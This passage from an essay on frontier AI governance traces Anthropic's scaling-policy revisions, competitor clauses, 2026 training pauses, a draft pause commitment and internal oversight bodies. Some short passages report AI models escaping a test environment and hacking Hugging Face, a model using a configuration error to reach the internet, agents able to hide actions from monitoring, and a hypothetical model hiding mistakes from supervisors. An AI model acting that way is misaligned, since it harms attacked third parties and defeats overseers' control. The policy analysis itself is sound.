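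| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces safety levels, the pause commitment and tests every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between tests, replaces fixed tests with an overall case that a model is far from a threshold, and adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one |
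| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment and introduces public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
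| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again and limits who must see unredacted reports |

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It argued that the three-month interval forced teams to rush, and extended it to six months. In May 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it began applying the standard, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats didn't depend on such theft. Each decision is defensible by itself, but in both cases the company met a demanding rule partly by changing it.

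### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. The first was that it could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but a company that is unsure whether its model has crossed one will struggle to persuade them.

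Anthropic's old policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The case had to explain how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

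Anthropic also blamed slow governments. It had expected them to help with the hardest safeguards in time, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company may be unable to put some of those safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

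Its last reason was competition, the race described earlier. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive safeguard or even a pause.

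Ambiguity is the least convincing of these reasons for dropping the pause. Anthropic had already handled uncertainty at ASL-3 by assuming the worst and applying the safeguards. That rule would still work at higher levels, but it would cost much more. Competition and cost therefore seem to explain most of the change. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers overtake it.

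### What replaced it

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections. It now only recommends the stronger security needed to stop states from stealing models, and promises to argue for it.

It kept a duty to delay in some circumstances, depending on its competitors:

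| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
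| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless | Nothing specific | No |

The last row does not appear in the policy but follows from the others. It describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous, which is also the one Anthropic says it is preparing for. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, and it makes clear in version 3.1 that it remains free to do so, but every company already has that freedom.

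"Highly capable" has an unusually exact definition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and doubling the pace would make that an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

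Two kinds of public document partly replace the old commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it went ahead with them. They also cover some models that only its own staff use. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are public goals it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

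The goals vary in difficulty. Anthropic set a goal to launch ambitious research projects on security and had met it by April 2026, within about six weeks, but this was not much of a test because launching a project is easy. It then replaced this with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a better test. The company wanted an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by 1 January 2027 but finished on 6 October 2026. Anyone can compare the result with the original wording, although Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal. On 19 October it added a goal closer to the old pause commitment, which is to publish a policy framework on how fast AI development should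 go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### What critics and GovAI's researchers concluded

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises.

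That escape clause did exist, but it was much narrower at first. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people go on believing the pause was binding.

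In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's honesty about its intentions but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another when they need to coordinate. In a second post on the details, he describes the new version of the policy as a plan of action and warns that Anthropic can change it at any time. He sees little in it that would stop the company from doing what it already wanted.

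Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first but became more positive. They worry that without the commitment Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and perhaps moved governments to act, but a report would not have the same effect if the company admits that risks are too high and continues anyway. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not have kept. They also value the Risk Reports because no other developer explained such decisions in a structured way.

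They still think that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its competitors. Their suggestions include minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would be much of a burden compared with a pause. They also notice that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. This means that when nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic's default is now to continue rather than to be cautious.

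### The new version's first test

The policy's first serious test came in autumn 2026, when METR, whose findings moved the forecasts described earlier, checked what Anthropic's August Risk Report said about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but added that they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

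A few days later, Anthropic reached a similar position in a different way. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

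Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But the policy requires Anthropic to get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. It's unclear whether that requirement applies if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has.

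METR's work also shows how far an outside check can currently go. METR saw internal data, interviewed staff, and could say publicly when a redaction affected its findings. Yet Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgment of material that few other people can see.

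On 30 November Anthropic slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, it paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

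So a company can pause without having promised to, which weakens the case that dropping the commitment was a disaster. But Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day period. When a company sets the length of its own delay, outsiders have no standard for judging whether it is too short.

### Competitor clauses at other companies

By April 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did. In December 2023 OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it would stop developing a model if the risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase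 the risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Google DeepMind took a similar step in February 2025. It described the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. It gave no comparable list of conditions.

In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that wording, if a competitor released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer be unique, and the duty to stop would lapse without any change to the framework.

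Of the three, OpenAI's clause is the most useful to copy, because the company must announce any use of it. The clause is still weak on evidence, since OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions.

### Did OpenAI's framework stop a training run?

In August 2026 a pause commitment appeared to work for the first time, at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that Astra, then unreleased, presented a critical cybersecurity risk, and that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level of risk. OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

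The dates and OpenAI's own explanation make the case less clear, because they suggest that the framework's threshold did not cause the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident, and OpenAI did not decide that Astra might be critical until 7 August.

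The threshold did affect Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. By 18 August, some Astra training was running under the strictest security controls, and many other jobs remained on hold until they could meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to reach the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

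OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It described this as part of an approach that goes beyond the current framework, and set no date or test for starting the run. Reports that OpenAI paused a large run are correct, but the evidence that it did so because of the framework is weak.

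The Astra slowdown is the better example. The company named a threshold in advance, found preliminary evidence that a model had reached it, and acted before it was certain. It also accepted burdens such as monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But much of the computing power taken from Astra went to other models, so the commitment slowed Astra's development more than the company's overall work.

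It also did not prevent the next failure, in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

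*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 2 September Anthropic, which no longer had a pause commitment, had also revealed a temporary halt to some training. Both companies stopped after AI agents had attacked real systems. A visible incident seems to make a company stop at least as reliably as a written threshold does, but a commitment is meant to make it stop before an incident happens.

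### A draft commitment on AGI ethics

The following draft is for the company from the last section, which has 2,000 technical staff and 20,000 units of computing power. It combines all four kinds of promise.

1. The commitment takes effect when either the company or its outside reviewer can no longer rule out that AI has doubled the company's rate of progress, or will within six months. If neither has reached a decision by 1 January 2028, it takes effect then. It covers the whole company, whichever model is responsible.
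2. For at least 60 days, the company starts no training run larger than its largest so far and does not use new models to build their successors. Before resuming, it publishes its evidence that it can control the next model, along with the reviewer's opinion of that evidence.
3. By the end of the same 60 days, the company publishes its answers to four questions. Who may give orders to automated researchers, and who may overrule them? Which findings would change how it trains, copies or deletes models? What share of its gains will it give up, and to whom? What chance of catastrophe does it think it is imposing on the public, and how has it sought their agreement?
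4. If a competitor passes the same threshold without pausing, the board may resume work after 60 days even if the reviewer is not satisfied. It must name the competitor, publish its evidence and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It still owes the answers in clause 3.
5. The company names one executive who is responsible for all of this. If that person leaves, the chief executive takes over until the board names a successor.
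6. Starting now, the company spends at least 1% of its technical staff's time and 1.5% of the computing power it uses each quarter on AGI ethics alone. It doesn't count product work, and it takes nothing from teams that handle present harms. It publishes the figures every quarter and makes up any shortfall in the next.
7. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, or a similar body without shares in the company, chooses the reviewer. The company pays two years' fees in advance. The reviewer sees unredacted records, tests whether fixes work, and may say publicly when a redaction hides evidence that affects its conclusions.
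8. The company gives six months' public notice before weakening or leaving the commitment. The old terms apply to any threshold it crosses in that time. It also deposits $1.5 billion with an independent trustee, who gives the money to outside researchers if the company breaks the terms or leaves within five years.

| Clause | Past failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Anthropic could not settle whether models had crossed its thresholds, and had reason not to declare that they had |
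| 2. Pause | Anthropic chose a 14-day wait when its chief executive recommended 60 to 90, and OpenAI set no test for restarting its largest run |
| 3. Written answers | Safety frameworks leave out power, gains, consent and moral status |
| 4. Competitors | Google DeepMind set no clear conditions for following others down, and Meta's duty could lapse without notice |
| 5. Owner | OpenAI dissolved the team to which it had promised computing power |
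| 6. Budget | OpenAI tied its 20% to an old total and never explained how to count it |
| 7. Outside check | Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, and nobody outside OpenAI had verified its fixes |
| 8. Withdrawal | Anthropic could drop its pause commitment as soon as it published a new version |

The budget clause requires at least 20 people and 300 units of computing power. The company planned to assign 22 people and 360 units to work on control, power, moral status and gains, so it could cut back a little in a bad quarter without breaking the commitment. Because the minimum is a percentage of current use, it rises as the company grows.

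Under the draft, a finding like the one in METR's review of 5 November would start the pause that day, because a reviewer who finds it plausible that a company has crossed a threshold cannot rule it out. The minimum pause of sixty days would then run to 4 January. Anthropic has chosen to postpone its next training run to January, so the minimum pause is not far from the delay one leading developer has already accepted.

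The size of the deposit depends on what a pause would cost. If the company lost $20 million in profit for each day of delay, 60 days would cost it $1.2 billion, and a deposit of $1.5 billion would make breaking the promise more expensive than keeping it. But a pause could cost far more if investors think the company is losing the race. A 1% fall in the value of a $1 trillion company is $10 billion, and no board is likely to deposit that much. The draft therefore has a competitor clause, which at least makes the company stop for 60 days and explain itself. Without the clause, the company would probably abandon the commitment when the pressure was greatest.

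The deposit will be the hardest clause to get a company to sign. If the company refuses, the six months' notice is still worth keeping, because it places no burden on the company until it wants to leave.

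## Giving someone inside the company the power to insist

A written commitment needs someone inside the company to enforce it when it becomes inconvenient. Developers have given this job to research teams, risk officers, board committees, a trust and a charity. Most of these can only advise, a few can replace directors, and very few can stop a release on their own.

### Why forward-looking teams lose arguments

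A team that studies what could go wrong with next year's model doesn't have the users, revenue or launch date that a chatbot team has, and if it does its job well, the harms it studies don't happen. Other teams see its requests as a drain on their resources, because they lose the use of some chips or have to lend an engineer for a week. No product manager loses anything if the company cuts the team in a reorganisation.

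Often the team also has no right to delay a release. Suppose a researcher finds signs on Monday that a model due to launch on Thursday hides mistakes from the people supervising it, and needs ten days to find out whether the problem is real. If the launch requires the researcher's signature, the company has to wait. If the researcher can only advise, the launch goes ahead unless someone senior agrees within three days to delay it on incomplete evidence. A team that tests for bias would more often have a failed test to show by Thursday.

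OpenAI's internal procedure is advisory. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that a Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

### What happened to OpenAI's teams

OpenAI has set up at least four teams to look ahead, and has closed or rearranged all of them.

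| Team | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Work out how to align AI much more capable than people | Formed in July 2023, gone by May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | Closed in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promote the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Formed in September 2024, closed in early 2026 |
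| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from models and design safeguards | Formed in October 2023; OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026 |

OpenAI's Superalignment team, the one with the 20% pledge, lasted less than a year. OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team just as the team's head, Miles Brundage, left and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. The timing looks bad, although a team built around one person may not outlast that person anyway.

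Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's chief futurist. By August 2026, he, the ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, and the safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, had all left, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Because we don't know why they left, their departures are weak evidence of a dispute over safety.

What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team is contested. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the newspaper as saying that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture.

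OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both describe specialists who each look after one subject, and they differ on whether those specialists still form a team. It would be more useful to know whether anyone still writes a single judgment covering all of a model's catastrophic risks. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic only in February, will now concentrate on AI that improves itself. Self-improvement is one of the most important AGI questions, and the change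 could bring it more attention, but it could also mean that the person who used to compare all the risks now studies one of them.

### Separate teams, or safety work in every team?

Companies have good reasons to spread safety work across teams. Specialists who sit with engineers hear about a design while it is still easy to change, whereas a separate team may first see a model a few weeks before launch. A separate team can also lead other employees to treat safety as someone else's job. OpenAI's July incident involved its own research systems, and the engineers who run such systems every day are well placed to spot their weaknesses.

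However, a specialist who reports to the head of a product has to criticise their boss's launch to raise a concern. Specialists in separate teams can also miss risks that combine. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it is also good at hiding from monitors, but two specialists who each assess one of these abilities could both find it acceptable. A separate safety team is also easier for outsiders to follow, because newspapers notice when a company closes one but are unlikely to notice if ten product teams each reassign one safety engineer.

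Spreading ethics work across product teams suits present harms better than AGI. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the team that runs the product can fix it. But no product team is responsible for deciding who may give orders to an automated research staff, or what the company would owe a model with moral status, so a company that relies only on product teams is likely to leave those questions unassigned.

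A mixed arrangement seems best. In the example company with 2,000 technical staff, the 48 people whose work serves both aims could work within product and research teams. The 22 who work only on AGI ethics could form a central group that writes the overall judgment on each model. This group should also decide the 48's pay and promotion, because otherwise their careers would depend on the managers whose launches they may have to delay.

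### What the failed dismissal at OpenAI showed

A board of directors has more power than any team, but OpenAI's board found in 2023 that legal power is not always enough. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. The directors were legally free to dismiss him and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, campaigned for Altman's return, along with venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

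This episode is weak evidence about whether a board can stop a company on safety grounds. An independent review later found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. They also told staff very little. A board that could point to a failed safety test might have kept more support.

Still, the directors could not make 700 people come to work or replace Microsoft's computing power. Dismissing a chief executive is also an extreme way to deal with one dangerous model, because it puts everybody's job and shares at risk. Staff would have less reason to revolt if a board held back a single release for 30 days. A board therefore needs smaller powers that it can use without threatening the whole company.

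### Who could hold the authority

The table compares the main candidates. "None known" means that there is no clear public example, since a company can settle a disagreement privately.

| Body | Powers | Who appoints it | Uses of those powers over safety | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director of the company | Its own board | None known since 2025 | Nobody in the company, though many people sit on both boards |
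| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require changes or halt a release | The Foundation's board | No halt known | The Foundation's board, by changing its members |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Existing trustees | Has appointed directors, but no removal known | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Oversees risk for the board | The board | None known | The full board |
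| Risk officer | Whatever the company grants | Usually the chief executive | Varies | Usually the chief executive |
| Ethics board | Usually only advice | The company | Some members have resigned in protest | The company |

**The OpenAI Foundation and its committee.** In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, the legal form Anthropic also has. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and holds 26% of its shares. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reports that the Foundation could keep that control even if it sold its shares (*OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制*, 2026).

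The weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often have to overrule themselves. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that many of them joined after Altman's reinstatement. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

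The Safety and Security Committee is more promising because it has the smaller power that the 2023 board lacked. Under the memorandum, it can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, so he helped to oversee his own decisions, but he left the committee that September. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, now serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

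OpenAI paused training and held back a model in 2026, but it isn't clear whether the committee ordered any of this or managers acted first. If the committee only approved delays that managers already wanted, it has not yet shown that it can impose one they oppose.

The five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that directors tend to put shareholders first, even when the law allows them to consider everyone, because shareholders can elect, remove and sue them and the public cannot. The trust is meant to give a majority of the board someone besides shareholders to answer to.

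It cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. To stop a release that managers wanted, the trust would have to go through several steps:

1. The trustees find out about the release. Anthropic must notify them in advance of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but nothing public shows that ordinary releases are among them.
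2. They ask the directors they appointed to object, and replace any who refuse.
3. Those directors win a vote of the full board.
4. The board instructs the chief executive to stop, or appoints a new one.
5. The trust survives any attempt by stockholders to change its powers.

In 2026 the trust would have had trouble with the third step. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reviewed each board seat in October, before the company's shares began trading. One of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, so its three appointees faced three other directors. Under the rules at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust was entitled to appoint a majority but could have lost a vote to the person it was supposed to check, a problem it could have solved by filling the vacant seat.

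The fifth step is the hardest to assess. Large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust without its consent, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) adds that the required majority grows over time. When loops wrote, Anthropic had not published the agreement containing the details, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody intended it to. Mowshowitz concluded after reading the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has given a formal role to a group much like the one that informally reversed the OpenAI dismissal.

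Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This is a fair concern about whether a model is under control, but AGI ethics also covers questions such as who will share in the gains from AI. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, may be well suited to ask that question. The trust added him in 2026, and Anthropic said his experience would help it respond to AI's effects on workers and economies. The trust can raise almost any question about the public interest but has only indirect power over a release. OpenAI's committee has direct power over releases, but its subject is safety and security, which leaves out most questions about gains and moral status.

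KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither has a background in AI research, so the committee needs expert staff who don't report to the managers it oversees. It is also unclear whether the committee can halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law academic who studies AI governance, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board on such decisions.

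A risk officer works in the company every day and can object long before a board meets. But the officer depends on the chief executive, who usually chooses them and can move them to other work. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve required the largest banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. A developer could adopt the same rule and let only the committee dismiss the officer. Whitehead notes, however, that most of the banks that failed in the crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper, so a reporting line is not enough.

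In October 2024 Anthropic gave its equivalent job, Responsible Scaling Officer, to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Colleagues can't easily ignore a founder. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he was due to keep about 239 million shares after the share sale, so a delay he ordered could cost him more than almost anybody else.

Outside ethicists on an ethics board can raise questions that engineers miss, including questions about consent and moral status, but they seldom have the power to enforce their advice. Google announced an ethics council in March 2019 and cancelled it little more than a week later, after staff objected to one of its members. In 2022 the police equipment company Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of its ethics board had advised against a smaller trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked,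 but they left Axon without most of its advisers. An ethics board would be more useful if the company had to publish a reply to the board's advice before going ahead.

### What investors and share listings change

A share listing gives outsiders more information about a company, but it also gives managers a share price to worry about every day, and they may start worrying well before trading begins. According to the *Financial Times* report on Preparedness, OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining ahead of a listing. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports that OpenAI filed confidential listing papers in June 2026 but said it might wait, because it wanted to do unspecified things "that are likely easier as a private company".

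Anthropic, which listed in November, has protected its managers from outside investors. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four of them can be enough to decide these matters. Each founder also has ordinary shares with about 1.6% of the votes, so if all seven agree, they control roughly 61% (50.1% + 7 × 1.6%).

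Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the arrangement applies as long as at least three founders keep a minimum number of shares, and that their voting percentage doesn't fall if they sell down to that minimum. When the special share ends, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which should make a hostile takeover harder.

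This could help AGI ethics, because investors impatient with a delay can't vote the founders out. Anthropic has also warned, according to NDTV Profit, that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But the founders are investors too, and each was due to keep about 3.2% of the ordinary voting shares after the offering. That stake would be worth up to $48 billion if the whole company were worth $1.5 trillion. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, but the remaining fifth of each stake could still be worth nearly $10 billion.

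Directors can have smaller financial interests. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, was interested in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares. The proposed purchase for Liddell, who sits on the safety and risk committee, was $3 million. Hastings would not personally profit from shares held by the fund, but an outsider should still ask how much each person with authority over a release would lose if it were delayed.

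Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

Ordinary shareholders in such a company can still do several things:

- They can read its filings, question its directors and propose resolutions. A resolution that fails still puts a concern on record.
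- They can sue if they think the directors are ignoring the company's public purpose. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires them to own 2% of a listed company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. They would probably lose if the directors had made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.
- They can sell their shares, or refuse to buy any in the first place. Large investors have the most influence just before a listing, when the company wants their money and can still change its rules.

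Outside investors cannot outvote the founders, choose the trust's directors, demand to see confidential safety tests or order managers to delay a model. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus warns that the structure limits the influence of both institutional and individual investors.

Founder control can also hurt people whom AI is already harming. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. The activists had found a serious problem but lacked the votes to make the company deal with it.

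Campaigners have tried to use investors' interests differently at OpenAI. 中财网 reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, has asked the US securities regulator to make the company fully disclose the risks of its structure, including the Foundation's duty to put its charitable mission ahead of the share price. Full disclosure would help investors and make it harder for OpenAI to treat that duty as a formality later.

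### What employees can do

The 2023 revolt showed how much power employees have when developers compete to hire them. In less than a week, staff reversed a decision by a board that had final legal authority. But they used that power to restore a chief executive, and their shares gave them a financial reason to do so. They might not use it to support a delay.

Public resignations have a mixed record. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had more to do, and less than two weeks later OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests criticism helped, though the company may already have been planning the committee. But Leike moved to Anthropic, so OpenAI lost one of the people most likely to object next time. A resignation is most useful to outsiders when the person names a decision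 the company got wrong and says what it should have done.

Open letters let people object without leaving. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed one against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, so staff who win a concession need to keep checking that it still holds. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking developers not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, to foster a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail.

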